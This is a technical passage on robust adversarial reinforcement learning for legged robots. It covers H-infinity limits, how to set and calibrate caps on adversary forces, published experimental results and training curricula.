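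When the penalty weight is below 2, the adversary gains from every push, and doubling the push quadruples the gain, so its total gain has no upper limit. A better controller wouldn't prevent this, as working backwards from the end of an episode shows. With a weight of 1.8 and the best possible control, $P$ is 1 with one step left, 1.69 with two and 1.97 with three. In a four-step episode, a large first push $w$ therefore incurs a penalty of $1.8w^2$ for the adversary but adds about $1.97w^2$ to the protagonist's later loss.

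This threshold is the H-infinity limit of the system. The goal of H-infinity control is to find the controller with the smallest worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance energy. Here the smallest achievable ratio is 2, so no controller can keep the total finite if the adversary's penalty per unit of disturbance energy is below 2. For general linear systems, $P$ becomes a matrix that solves a Riccati equation, the matrix version of the calculation above. Lee and colleagues showed that in their setting a controller with a finite cost exists if and only if this equation has a solution with $0\preceq P\prec\gamma^2 I$, which corresponds to $P<c$ in the example.

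The idea is older than adversarial training. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) reports that Soviet researchers studied control as a game against a bounded disturbance in the early 1960s, and that interest revived in the 1980s when George Zames posed the problem in terms of frequencies. A similar threshold appears when a controller is risk-averse instead of designed against an adversary. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls it "neurotic breakdown" when the problem becomes infeasible because the risk-aversion parameter is too large.

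A limit on the price is not the same as a limit on the total the adversary may spend. Suppose the adversary has a fixed energy budget, $\sum_t w_t^2\le\alpha$. Mannini and Rawlings solve this problem by finding a price that has the same effect as the budget. In the example, over a long episode that starts at $x$, the worst-case cost is

$$\min_{c\ge 2}\;\left(Px^2+c\,\alpha\right),$$

where $P$ depends on $c$ as above. A budget of $0.044x^2$ corresponds to a price of 4, and a budget of $0.094x^2$ to a price of 3. Once the budget reaches $x^2/3$, the price is 2 and stays there. The protagonist then uses a gain of 1 however large the budget is, and each further unit of energy adds 2 to its cost.

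The right amount of caution therefore depends on the state as well as the budget. Near the target, where the remaining budget is large compared with the error, the best policy is the linear H-infinity controller. Mannini and Rawlings found that the best policy further away is nonlinear. In a companion paper on per-step caps (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026), they also found a nonlinear policy, which requires a separate Lagrange multiplier for each step.

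No finite energy budget makes this second task impossible, because the protagonist's control is unlimited. The first system failed at $W=0.909$ because its control was capped at 1. Real motors also have limits, so a designer should compare the adversary's force with what the robot's motors can counteract.

### RARL on a problem with a known answer

Problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs are useful for testing RARL because the equilibrium is known exactly. A training run that fails to reach it must have failed for a reason other than an impossible task. This is what Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found. One of their examples was

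$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,$$

with a cost of $x^2+u^2$ per step and a price of 2.0736 on $w^2$. Both players used linear policies, $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, and at the equilibrium $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$. They used exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain the results.

The protagonist first started at $K=-4.6$, which looks reasonable because, without an adversary, this policy shrinks the error to 63% of its previous size at every step. But when the adversary was trained against it, $L$ kept growing until the system became unstable, even with extremely small updates.

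At $K=-4.6$, the formula for a steady push gives a worst-case cost of 3.64 per unit of disturbance energy. The adversary's penalty is only 2.07 per unit, so it always gains by pushing harder and has no best response. The task is still solvable, because the system's H-infinity limit is 0.83, well below the penalty. The adversary was therefore too strong for the starting policy, but not for every policy.

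Zhang and colleagues call a policy robustly stabilising if it stabilises the system and keeps the adversary's gains finite. This condition is stricter than stability without an adversary. It is equivalent to an H-infinity norm below 1, which here means the worst-case cost is less than the adversary's penalty.

Even a robustly stabilising start didn't guarantee success. Another run on the same system started at $K=-6.6$, where the worst-case cost is 1.88, and each player had up to 100 updates per turn. The adversary converged to its best response, $L=-2.56$. When the protagonist trained against this fixed adversary, it moved towards policies that made the system unstable.

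This happens because the game is zero-sum, so the adversary's penalty for pushing counts as a gain for the protagonist. With $L=-2.56$, that penalty is $13.6x^2$ at every step. The protagonist's own penalty, $(1+K^2)x^2$, is smaller when $K$ is between −3.55 and 3.55. The protagonist can then gain by letting the error persist, since the adversary pushes in proportion to the error and is penalized for every push. As $K$ approaches −2.92, the error takes longer and longer to decay and the protagonist's apparent net gain grows without limit. Beyond that point the system is unstable. A cap on force wouldn't create this incentive, because the adversary would incur no penalty for its pushes.

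Zhang and colleagues proved that a more careful schedule avoids both failures. The protagonist must start with a robustly stabilising policy. The adversary then trains to its best response, the protagonist makes one sufficiently small update, and the two steps repeat. The protagonist's policy remains robustly stabilising after each update and converges to the equilibrium at a rate of $O(1/N)$, where $N$ is the number of updates.

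In simulations, they also repaired the bad start by adjusting $K=-4.6$ until its H-infinity norm fell below 1. They then trained both players with one update per turn, and this time training quickly reached the equilibrium. The system and the penalty on the adversary were unchanged, so the starting policy caused the first failure. In other simulations, simpler schedules usually worked from a robustly stabilising start and sometimes failed without one. In a few cases, schedules with several adversary updates per turn failed even from a good start.

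These results don't apply directly to walking robots, because the convergence proof covers only linear systems and the repair requires a way to compute or estimate the H-infinity norm. They do show that a protagonist that can make the robot stand up without an adversary isn't necessarily ready to train against one.

### A budget that is fatal in one place

In the linear examples, the adversary's force has the same effect on the next state wherever the machine is. The effect depends on position in the narrow-bridge case described earlier, which Schott and colleagues built into a small grid world. The protagonist starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a goal worth +1 in the top-left corner. Some cells end the episode with a reward of −1, and the route to the goal crosses the bridge. The adversary can alter the next-state probabilities within a fixed radius, measured by how much probability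 it moves and how far.

Robust value iteration finds the best policy against the worst allowed change in each state, while ordinary planning does not account for the adversary. In a comparison of the two, the robust planner avoided the path to the goal altogether when the radius was rather large.

A simplified version shows how one budget can have such different effects. Suppose the bridge is five cells long and the adversary can knock the protagonist sideways with probability $p$ at each step. In an open area, a knock costs a step or two. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Schott and colleagues used, each lost step reduces the value of the goal by only 0.1%. On the bridge, a knock costs the protagonist the goal and earns it −1. Ignoring the small discount, the expected return from crossing is

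$$(1-p)^5-\left(1-(1-p)^5\right)=2(1-p)^5-1.$$

This is 0.18 for $p=0.1$ and −0.34 for $p=0.2$. The protagonist gets 0 if it never crosses, so it should not cross once $p$ exceeds about 0.13.

Refusing to cross is then the correct response to the budget. Exact robust value iteration provably converges to the best worst-case policy, so better optimisation wouldn't get the protagonist across. But refusing is over-conservative if the real probability of a knock is much lower. With $p=0.02$, crossing would earn 0.81 on average, all of which a protagonist trained for $p=0.2$ would give up.

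Schott and colleagues point out that the right response also depends on whether there is another route. If a detour is only slightly worse, attacks near the bridge teach the protagonist a useful caution, which is to take the detour. If the bridge is the only way, disturbances there must be weak enough for the protagonist to recover. No single strength budget suits the whole grid when the open areas call for strong disturbances and the bridge allows only weak ones. The protagonist did reach the goal when trained with their method, which weakens the adversary where it would do too much damage. However, the grid is a toy problem, and their experiments with neural networks perturbed only the protagonist's observations, not the physics.

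### Does the adversary's strength have to be limited?

The warning by Pinto and colleagues that a strong enough adversary can always block the task leads to an argument for limiting its strength:

1. The protagonist learns by comparing the returns of the policies it tries, so some of them have to do better than others.
2. A strong enough adversary can make every policy fail about equally badly.
3. The protagonist then has no basis for improving.
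4. The adversary's strength therefore has to be limited.

The first step is true of reinforcement learning in general, and the third follows from the first two. The second is less clear, because "every policy" could mean every policy that exists or only those the protagonist tries.

If it means every possible policy, the argument holds for any training method. No optimiser can find a policy that holds the first system at $W=0.92$, or one that keeps the cost of the second finite at a price of 1.8. The designer has to reduce the budget or give the robot more control.

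If a large budget defeats only the policies that the protagonist tries, the optimiser may be causing the failure. The clearest evidence for this is the repaired run by Zhang and colleagues, in which a better starting point solved the same game with the same penalty on disturbances. Reddi and colleagues also blame the difficulty of the optimisation, because small changes in the adversary can abruptly change the protagonist's best response. They start with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make it more rational, which makes the problem easier without changing the force limit. Mannini and Rawlings cite a related observation by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen that, in games of this kind, a search that limits the size of each step can exclude part of the solution and miss the best answer. RARL's optimiser, TRPO, also limits the size of each step, although nobody has shown that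 this caused its failures on Hopper.

A designer who has only one optimiser and can't find a better starting policy may still have to weaken the adversary, whatever the cause of the failure. Zhai and colleagues also warn that an overly strong adversary can make the final policy less robust. These are reasons to limit the adversary for now, but they don't show that the target budget is too high. Researchers who cap the force at the point where training collapses may be measuring the weakness of their training method instead of the robot's limits.

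A single policy that withstands the adversary at a given budget proves that the task is possible, but no number of failed training runs can prove it impossible. Proving that requires a physical argument. On Hopper, for instance, a steady upward force greater than the robot's weight would lift it off the ground, and no policy could hop. Below such a bound, a collapse doesn't show that the task is impossible, so the designer can try a different starting policy or training schedule at the same force before lowering the target.

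## Tying the budget to physical plausibility

A cap set at the point where training collapses depends on the training method as well as the robot. A designer can instead estimate the disturbances produced by the conditions the robot will meet and use that estimate as the target budget. The budget then has a physical meaning, such as the hardest shove the robot should survive.

### From expected conditions to a number

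Engineers can measure some disturbances directly. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to find weaknesses in walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One adversary could falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation. To measure the estimate's actual error, the researchers compared it with motion-capture readings while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. The largest errors were almost 3 degrees, in line with the 3-degree limit they gave the adversary. A force gauge could similarly measure how hard people push a robot.

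Other disturbances require a calculation. The force of wind on a robot is roughly

$$F=\tfrac12\,\rho\,C_d\,A\,v^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), $C_d$ is a drag coefficient, $A$ is the area facing the wind and $v$ is the wind speed. With $C_d=1$ and an area of half a square metre, a wind of 10 m/s pushes with 30 N and a wind of 20 m/s with 120 N. Because the force grows with the square of the speed, the designer should use the strongest expected gust, not the average wind.

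A payload adds weight and resists acceleration. A 5 kg load pulls down with 49 N, and pulls back with another 10 N when the robot accelerates forward at 2 m/s². An error in the simulated mass has the same effect. If engineers know a 50 kg robot's mass only to within 10%, the error could be as large as 5 kg, the mass of this payload.

Errors in friction also translate into forces. A foot's maximum grip is the friction coefficient times the load on it. When a 50 kg robot stands on two feet, each carries about 245 N. If the coefficient is 0.5 in reality but 0.6 in the simulator, each foot has about 25 N less grip than in simulation.

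### Newtons, body weight and speed

A force in newtons means little without the mass of the robot. Suppose an adversary pushes a 50 kg robot sideways with 100 N for 0.2 seconds. As a share of body weight, and as a change of velocity if nothing resists, the push is

$$\frac{F}{mg}=\frac{100}{50\times 9.81}\approx 0.20,\qquad \Delta v=\frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}=\frac{100\times 0.2}{50}=0.4\ \text{m/s}.$$

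The change in velocity is the more useful figure for a short push, because the robot must absorb it with a step or two. For a steady force, the share of body weight is more useful. A robot under a constant sideways force of 20% of its weight has to lean as if it stood on a slope of about 11.5 degrees.

On a 20 kg robot, the same push equals 51% of body weight and changes the robot's velocity by 1 m/s. A designer who copies a cap from another robot should therefore copy the ratio of force to body weight rather than the force itself. Converting a cap this way also makes it easier to spot unrealistic values. Shi and colleagues give 10,000 N on a 50 kg robot as an example of an unrealistic attack. That force is 20 times the robot's weight and would accelerate it to 40 m/s in 0.2 seconds.

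Body weight does not show whether the motors can respond. In *ADAPT*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a humanoid controller that receives a running estimate of the unexpected forces and torques on the robot. They scale the estimate as

$$\left[\frac{F}{mg},\ \frac{\tau}{mg\,\ell},\ \frac{\tau_j}{\tau_j^{\max}}\right],$$

where $F$ and $\tau$ are the unexpected force and torque on the body, $\ell$ is a reference length, $\tau_j$ is the unexpected torque at joint $j$ and $\tau_j^{\max}$ is the most that joint's motor can deliver. The purpose of the scaling is to keep the policy's inputs comparable between training stages, but a designer could express a strength budget in the same terms.

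An adversary that pulls a foot sideways with 15 N, 0.6 metres below the hip, produces a torque of up to 9 newton-metres (N·m) at the hip. If the hip motor can deliver 80 N·m, the pull takes up 11% of its capacity. But if walking already requires 70 N·m at that moment, only 10 N·m is left, and the pull takes up 90% of it. The motor's spare capacity is therefore a better guide for setting the budget than its maximum torque.

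### Caps in use

The table compares caps on learned adversaries in three studies. The first eight rows come from Reddi and colleagues, who gave no units. The last two come from *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (2024), in which Long, Yu and colleagues trained two four-legged robots, Aliengo and A1, with A1 learning to walk on its hind legs.

| Study | Robot or task | Where the force acts | Cap |
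|---|---|---|---|
| Reddi and colleagues | Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | both links | 0.0005 |
| | Cartpole and Pendulum | pole | 0.005 |
| | Ball in Cup and Reacher | ball; arm | 0.1 |
| | Cheetah | feet and torso | 1.0 |
| | Hopper | foot and torso | 1.0 |
| | Walker | feet | 1.0 |
| | Quadruped, running | torso | 10 |
| | Quadruped, maze | spread over the whole body | 600 |
| Shi and colleagues | ANYmal, simple controller | base | 100 N on each horizontal axis |
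| | ANYmal, competition controller | feet | 15 N |
| Long and colleagues | Aliengo | body | 100 N |
| | A1 on its hind legs | body | 50 N |

Only the ANYmal caps are explicitly based on the conditions a robot meets. Shi and colleagues argue that field experience with robots should determine both the range of an attack and how fast it can change. The forces on the base represent pushes and payloads, and the forces on the feet represent stumbling and slipping. However, they describe no measurement behind the 100 N or the 15 N comparable to their test of the orientation error. For a 50 kg robot on two feet, a 15 N sideways pull on one foot reduces grip as much as a 0.06 drop in the friction coefficient, which is a modest error.

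Reddi and colleagues chose their caps to challenge the protagonist without making its policy collapse. The caps differ by a factor of 1.2 million between Acrobot and the maze, and the table of limits does not compare them with the size of any real disturbance. In the pendulum task, the pole has a mass of 0.1 and the cap is 0.005. If the units are kilograms and newtons, the cap is about half a per cent of the weight of the pole alone.

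Long and colleagues limited the force to 100 N "for sake of robot capability", so the limit reflects what the robot can withstand rather than what it is likely to encounter. In their preliminary experiment, training collapsed when random forces of up to 100 N acted from the start, but succeeded when the maximum rose gradually to 100 N. A collapse in training is therefore a poor guide to capability, since the robot could cope with these forces even though an untrained policy could not learn from them.

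ADAPT also trains with external forces, but no adversary chooses them. The robot first learns to walk undisturbed, then Lyu and colleagues apply increasing forces to selected parts of its body. A force limit in that setting is not directly comparable with a cap on a learned adversary, because the adversary would aim the same force at the robot's weak points.

### Plausible forces that topple a robot

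The ANYmal experiments show how much the aim matters. Shi and colleagues commanded the simple controller to walk at 0.4 m/s on flat ground and tested it with four kinds of random push, all within the same 100 N range. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made it fall every time. They also had 100 volunteers with a background in robotics attack the robot with joysticks for five minutes each, and only three made it fall.

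Caps that are plausible individually can also be dangerous in combination. The competition controller had guided ANYmal through a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in tunnels and caves. Its adversaries could use forces of up to 15 N on the feet, orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, or misleading velocity commands. No single kind of attack made the robot fall, but every combination of two did. A designer who checks each cap separately could therefore allow combined attacks that the robot can't withstand.

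A small difference in a cap can also change whether an attack succeeds. In a test on the real robot, the researchers combined orientation errors with misleading commands. The attack destabilised the robot when the errors were capped at 3 degrees, but not at 2. A designer who had rounded the measured error down to 2 degrees would have concluded that the robot was safe.

The researchers then continued training the controller with the adversary present in 5% of cases and random disturbances in the rest. Afterwards, new adversaries failed to topple it even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Its average error in following velocity commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on all four test terrains, so the extra robustness had little effect on nominal performance. They kept the adversary's share small because a large share can make the policy over-conservative. The budget therefore includes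 the frequency of attacks as well as the caps on their size.

### Limits on how fast a disturbance can change

A cap on the strength of each push still lets an adversary reverse direction 50 times a second, which few winds or people could do. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary without further limits, it jumped between its extremes in this way, whereas the orientation errors they had measured on the real robot rarely changed sign rapidly.

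They therefore limited how much each attack on the competition controller could change in one 0.02-second step to a tenth of that attack's maximum. For the foot forces, this is 1.5 N per step, or 75 N per second. The adversary needs 0.2 seconds to build up to the full 15 N and 0.4 seconds to reverse a full force.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, use the same idea for an adversary that alters the protagonist's observations or motor commands. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, it must satisfy

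$$\|p_t\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\varepsilon.$$

They set $\bar\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon/5$, so a complete reversal takes ten steps. These limits apply per step, so a designer who changes the controller's frequency has to adjust $\bar\varepsilon$ to keep the same limit per second.

The GRAD training method keeps a collection of protagonists and a collection of adversaries. In each round, it trains a new protagonist against a mixture of the existing adversaries and a new adversary against a mixture of the existing protagonists. It then adds both to the collections and recalculates the mixtures so that neither side can gain by choosing differently among its existing policies.

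A limit on change removes options from the adversary, so it cannot make the true worst case more harmful. Yet the trained adversaries often became more harmful. Liang and colleagues tested policies from WocaR-PPO, a robust training method that uses no learned adversary, against adversaries that altered the motor commands. On four of five tasks, the return was 2.5% to 12.5% lower under the adversary with limited changes than under the unrestricted one. The unrestricted adversaries had probably not found their best attacks. Searching among fewer sequences is easier, so the limit can increase an adversary's rationality while reducing its budget.

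The researchers also argue that an adversary free to change direction at every step makes the protagonist too cautious. Their results provide little support for this claim. In one comparison, they trained the two players in turn, once with the limit on changes in the motor commands and once without. With the limit, nominal performance was 0.1% to 4% lower on all five tasks. When GRAD and this alternating method both trained against limited adversaries, GRAD's returns under attack were 7% to 34% higher, but that difference comes from the training method, not the limit.

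Time-constrained robust MDPs, the proposal by Zouitine and colleagues (2024), apply a limit of this kind to the physics itself. If $\psi_t$ lists the masses, friction coefficients and other quantities at step $t$, the adversary must keep them within their ranges and also satisfy

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L.$$

Suppose a robot's mass may lie between 45 and 55 kg, with $L=0.01$ kg per step and 50 steps per second. The adversary then needs 20 seconds to move from one end of the range to the other, so during a ten-second episode the robot stays heavy, stays light, or slowly changes mass. With $L=0$ the mass is unknown but constant, which correctly describes an identification error. A larger $L$ suits quantities that vary during an episode, such as friction on a patchy floor.

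### A penalty on abrupt adversaries

A designer can also encourage smooth attacks through the adversary's neural network. Shi and colleagues added a penalty to the adversary's training that is proportional to

$$\prod_i\|\theta^i\|_\infty,$$

where $\theta^i$ is the matrix of weights in layer $i$, and its norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For common activation functions, this product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. If the two layers of a small network have norms of 3 and 2, a change of 0.1 in the input can change the output by at most 0.6.

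This penalty restrains the disturbance less directly than a per-step limit does. It makes the force a smooth function of the robot's state, but the state can change abruptly, for instance when a foot hits the ground. The penalty also discourages large weights without forbidding them.

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used the same penalty to train a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The adversary alters what the robot senses, its motor commands, its joint controller settings and its motor torques, but applies no external forces. At each step it also chooses whether to attack, and it incurs a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every step on which it does. It rarely attacked on flat ground but did attack as the robot began to climb stairs.

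The penalty per attack, $\lambda$, strongly affected training. On a task in which the robot copied human movements, the protagonist's return rose as $\lambda$ increased from 0.001 to 0.1, then fell as $\lambda$ increased to 10, because the adversary attacked too rarely. The researchers also compared selective adversaries with ones that attacked at every step, at four levels of perturbation. As the level rose, policies trained against constant attacks lost more of their return in the unperturbed simulator. The robot seems to have learned from constant attacks to be cautious even where it was stable.

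On the real robot, the selectively trained policy crossed slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass in 90 of 100 attempts, while a policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 64 of 100. The gap was widest on stairs, at 85% against 45%. These trials compare two complete training methods, so they don't isolate the contribution of the smoothness penalty.

### A bound on cost per newton

Instead of asking which forces are plausible, Long and colleagues asked how much performance the robot should lose for a given force. They define the cost $C_t$ as the gap between the highest possible task reward at a step and the reward the robot earned. The task reward covers following velocity commands, staying upright and keeping the body at the right height. If $d_t$ is the adversary's force, the aim is a policy for which

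$$\sum_t \mathbb E\left[C_t-\eta\|d_t\|\right]<0$$

over a long run. With $\eta=0.01$ per newton, forces that average 50 N may cost the robot at most 0.5 units of reward per step on average.

The adversary maximises the discounted total of $C_t-\eta\|d_t\|$, so $\eta$ is also the penalty per unit of force. It resembles the penalty coefficient in H-infinity control, whose lowest workable value is the H-infinity limit, except that the penalty here is proportional to the force rather than to its square.

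Requiring the protagonist to meet the bound at every step would be too strict, since even a good policy needs time to recover from a push. The researchers therefore use

$$\mathbb E\left[\eta\|d_t\|-C_t+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\right]>0,$$

where $V(s)$ is a neural network's estimate of the future cost from state $s$. A robot that is still paying for an earlier push satisfies the constraint as long as it is moving to a state with a sufficiently lower expected cost. Training repeats these steps:

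1. Run both players in 4,096 parallel simulations for 100 steps and record the costs and forces.
2. Improve the protagonist on its usual objective plus $\lambda$ times the left side of the constraint.
3. Improve the adversary on $C_t-\eta\|d_t\|$.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the protagonist violates the constraint and lower it otherwise.
5. Move $\eta$ a tenth of the way towards the measured ratio of total cost to total force.

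The last step adjusts $\eta$, the penalty on the adversary's force, to follow the protagonist's progress. If a batch has an average cost of 1.5 and an average force of 100 N, the ratio of cost to force is 0.015, and an $\eta$ of 0.01 rises to 0.0105. The penalty rises when the adversary does a lot of damage and falls as the protagonist learns to resist it. The 100 N cap applies throughout.

Long and colleagues prove that a policy meets the bound if it satisfies the constraint in every state it visits over the long run. The proof adds up the constraint over time, so the values of $V$ cancel except at the two ends, which don't affect the long-run average. But training enforces the constraint only on average, only against the current adversary, and with a value of $\eta$ that loosens when the protagonist does badly. The bound also can't hold for very small forces, because a walking robot doesn't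 follow its commands perfectly even when nothing pushes it.

The researchers compared four policies on slopes, stairs and uneven ground, including one trained with the adversary but without the constraint. Under random forces of up to 100 N, that policy failed immediately on every terrain, while the policy trained with the constraint did as well as or better than one trained on random forces. Both policies trained with an adversary had faced the same 100 N cap, so the cap alone can't explain the failure.

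The researchers then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The policy trained with the full method withstood many attacks, while the others fell at the first. It also followed commands more accurately under repeated half-second pushes of 150 N. The policy for walking on hind legs had trained with forces of up to 50 N, but it fell much less often than its baseline under 0.2-second pushes of 100 to 150 N.

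### Dissipation inequalities

The relaxed constraint is an example of what control theorists call a dissipation inequality. In its usual form,

$$S(x_{t+1})-S(x_t)\le\gamma^2\|w_t\|^2-\|z_t\|^2,$$

where $w_t$ is the disturbance, $z_t$ measures the error and control effort, and $S$ is a storage function, which can't be negative and plays the role of stored energy. The stored amount can grow only by what the disturbance supplies, less what the system pays in cost. Adding up the inequality over an episode shows that the total cost can't exceed $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy plus the amount stored at the start.

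The system with a price on each push, $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, provides a simple check. With a gain of 1, the control is $u_t=-x_t$, so the next state is $w_t$ and the cost at each step is $2x_t^2$. If the storage function is $S(x)=2x^2$, then

$$S(x_{t+1})-S(x_t)=2w_t^2-2x_t^2.$$

The inequality therefore holds exactly with $\gamma^2=2$, the system's H-infinity limit. The designer has proved a bound for every disturbance without training an adversary.

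Zhai and colleagues (2022) added a dissipation inequality to adversarial training to keep a strong adversary from destabilising the system. Unlike a fixed cap in newtons, this constraint ties the permitted disturbance to the protagonist's ability to absorb it. However, it is difficult to check, because doing so requires finding a suitable storage function and predicting the next state for each disturbance. Reddi and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because its model-based bound requires more knowledge of the system than they assumed.

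The method of Long and colleagues needs only a simulator, a task reward with a known maximum and a network that estimates future cost, with no equations of motion. In exchange, the designer gets a constraint that holds approximately in the simulated episodes instead of one proved for all disturbances. Neither constraint shows whether a force will occur in use, so the designer still needs measurements or field experience to choose a plausible cap.

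### Forces as a substitute for model error

So far, the forces have mostly represented real pushes. In RARL, they also represent errors in the simulator, and a realistic push may be a poor guide to the size of those. Suppose a robot is heavier than its simulated version by $\Delta m$. The force that would make up the difference is

$$F=-\Delta m\,(a+g\hat z),$$

where $a$ is the robot's acceleration and $\hat z$ points upwards. For an error of 5 kg, this is 49 N downwards when the robot stands still and zero when it is in free fall. A 49 N cap is therefore enough to imitate the heavier robot standing still, although it doesn't make the adversary's pushes follow this pattern.

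For other errors, a plausible push is much too weak to have the same effect. If a knee motor should switch from −30 to 30 N·m as the foot lands but responds one control step late, the torque is wrong by 60 N·m for that step. An adversary pulling on the foot, 0.3 metres from the knee, would need 200 N to have the same effect on the knee, which is over 13 times the cap on ANYmal's feet. Nobody expects a pull that strong in use, but a smaller cap would not prepare the robot for the delay.

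The best cap for handling model error therefore need not match any real push. Reddi and colleagues gave no physical basis for their caps, yet their policies became more robust to changed masses and friction. Without one, however, the designer has to find the cap by testing policies on altered physics, and a value that works for errors in mass may not work for delays.

One alternative is to correct the simulator. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues, 2025) describes TopA, a two-legged robot the team built, which is 70 cm tall and weighs 20 kg. Its knees and ankles belong to linkages that form closed loops, so turning the knee motor also moves the ankle. Most training pipelines ignore such loops and treat the leg as a simple chain of joints. The paper compares three policies, trained on the simplified model, the correct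 model, and the correct model with an adversary.

They tested the policies in simulation by applying constant forces to the torso, from −30 to 30 N in steps of 5 N, and measured the time until the robot fell, up to ten seconds.

| Training | Mean time to fall |
|---|---|
| Simplified model | 4.77 s |
| Correct model | 8.48 s |
| Correct model with adversary | 9.71 s |

Correcting the model added 3.71 seconds, and the adversary added a further 1.23. The ten-second limit may understate the adversary's contribution, since only 1.52 seconds were left to gain. But the policy trained with an adversary also had five extra rounds of 200 iterations each, and this additional training may account for part of its improvement.

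The strongest test force along one axis is 15% of TopA's weight. Training for all three policies also included sudden random pushes that changed the robot's velocity by up to 2.5 m/s. Delivering such a push in 0.2 seconds would take 250 N, or 127% of body weight. Policies trained with these pushes still fell under much weaker steady ones, so a high limit on brief pushes doesn't guarantee protection against a constant force. The adversary pushed the robot's feet and changed the velocity commands and the robot's sense of which way is down, so the improvement against forces on the torso carried over to a place the adversary had not attacked.

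If engineers can't remove an error from the simulator, they can let the adversary change the uncertain quantity itself. The G1 adversary does this by scaling the motor torques and controller settings. A range such as 90% to 110% of normal torque then has a direct physical meaning, and engineers can check the range by testing the motors.

ADAPT offers a way to measure pushes and model errors together. Lyu and colleagues start from the robot's equations of motion,

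$$M(q)\dot v+C(q,v)v+g(q)=\tau_m+\tau_e,$$

where the left side is the force that the robot's motion requires according to the model, $\tau_m$ is the contribution of the motors and $\tau_e$ is whatever remains. The remainder includes contact with people and payloads as well as errors in the modelled friction and mass. Computing it directly would require the acceleration $\dot v$, which is very noisy, so their estimator tracks the robot's momentum instead. A designer could record $\tau_e$ while a robot works and base a cap on its largest values, expressed as shares of body weight and motor capacity.

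Such a record would cover errors that no force gauge could detect. But the estimate depends on how the robot moves, so recordings from a careful walk would miss the errors that appear when it runs or stumbles. Filtering out sensor noise also smooths out the briefest disturbances.

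## Raising the budget during training

A designer can impose the target budget from the first episode or build up to it during training. A budget curriculum is a rule that changes the budget over training, usually by raising it. Some curricula follow a fixed timetable, while others raise the budget only when the protagonist's return is high enough.

### Why start with a weak adversary?

The argument for a curriculum has three premises: an untrained policy learns little under strong attack, skills learned under weak attack carry over to stronger attack, and the last stage still trains against the target budget. If all three are true, a curriculum makes training easier without giving up the protection the designer wants.

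Song (2024) argues in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* that adversaries often settle on a worst case from which the protagonist cannot learn. The table shows how often trained policies failed (for instance, by falling or crashing) in random test scenarios without an adversary. In Tessler and colleagues' takeover method, the adversary controlled about one step in ten during training.

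| Task | Plain training | RARL | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, obstacle course | 10.2% | 91.3% | 11.2% |
| Two-legged walker, weakened motors | 3.6% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Lunar lander, weakened engines | 5.2% | 73.6% | 2.2% |
| Walker, weakened motors | 4.3% | 79.0% | 3.9% |
| Hopper, weakened motors | 13.0% | 85.6% | 12.5% |

On four of the five tasks, RARL's policies failed far more often than policies trained without an adversary. Takeover did about as well as plain training or better, so a protagonist can face some adversaries from the start. The reward also matters. Reddi and colleagues found that methods without a curriculum did notably badly when the protagonist had to swing up a pole for a sparse reward, because the adversary could easily hinder the protagonist.

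A designer can also protect an untrained policy from a strong adversary without raising the budget gradually. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), adversarial training typically starts from a policy that has already trained to convergence. This is in effect a two-stage curriculum, with zero budget and then full budget. Intermediate stages are worth adding only if the jump between the two is too large.

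The capped system $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t+w_t$, with $|u_t|\le 1$ and $|w_t|\le W$, shows how large the jump can be. Suppose the machine starts at zero and the protagonist uses the rule $u=-kx$, up to its cap of 1. A steady outward push of $W$ moves the state towards $W/(k-0.1)$, where the rule needs a control of $kW/(k-0.1)$. This is within the cap only if

$$k\ge\frac{0.1}{1-W}.$$

The gain $k$ must be at least 0.2 for $W=0.5$, 0.5 for $W=0.8$ and 1 for $W=0.9$. A protagonist with a gain of 0.2 therefore fails badly if $W$ jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. If $W$ rises only to 0.55, a gain of 0.23 is enough, and the protagonist will probably find it by trying small variations on its current behavior.

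Skills carry over in this example because the required gain changes smoothly with the budget. But a walking robot might withstand light pushes by standing stiffly and hard pushes only by taking a step, so early practice could teach it the wrong habit. Song describes a similar problem in simulated sumo wrestling between four-legged robots. Some robots learned to win by waving their legs to confuse the opponent instead of pushing it, and such tricks destabilise training most early on, when opponents are still unskilled.

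Song also tested how the similarity of training scenarios affects learning on the obstacle course. Training on similar scenarios that the policy had failed gave a final failure rate of 4.0%, compared with 24.5% for unrelated scenarios that it had failed. Repeating a single scenario gave a rate of 33.3%, so similarity without variety was not enough. The scenarios differed in their obstacles, not in the strength of an adversary, so these results support gradual force ramps only by analogy.

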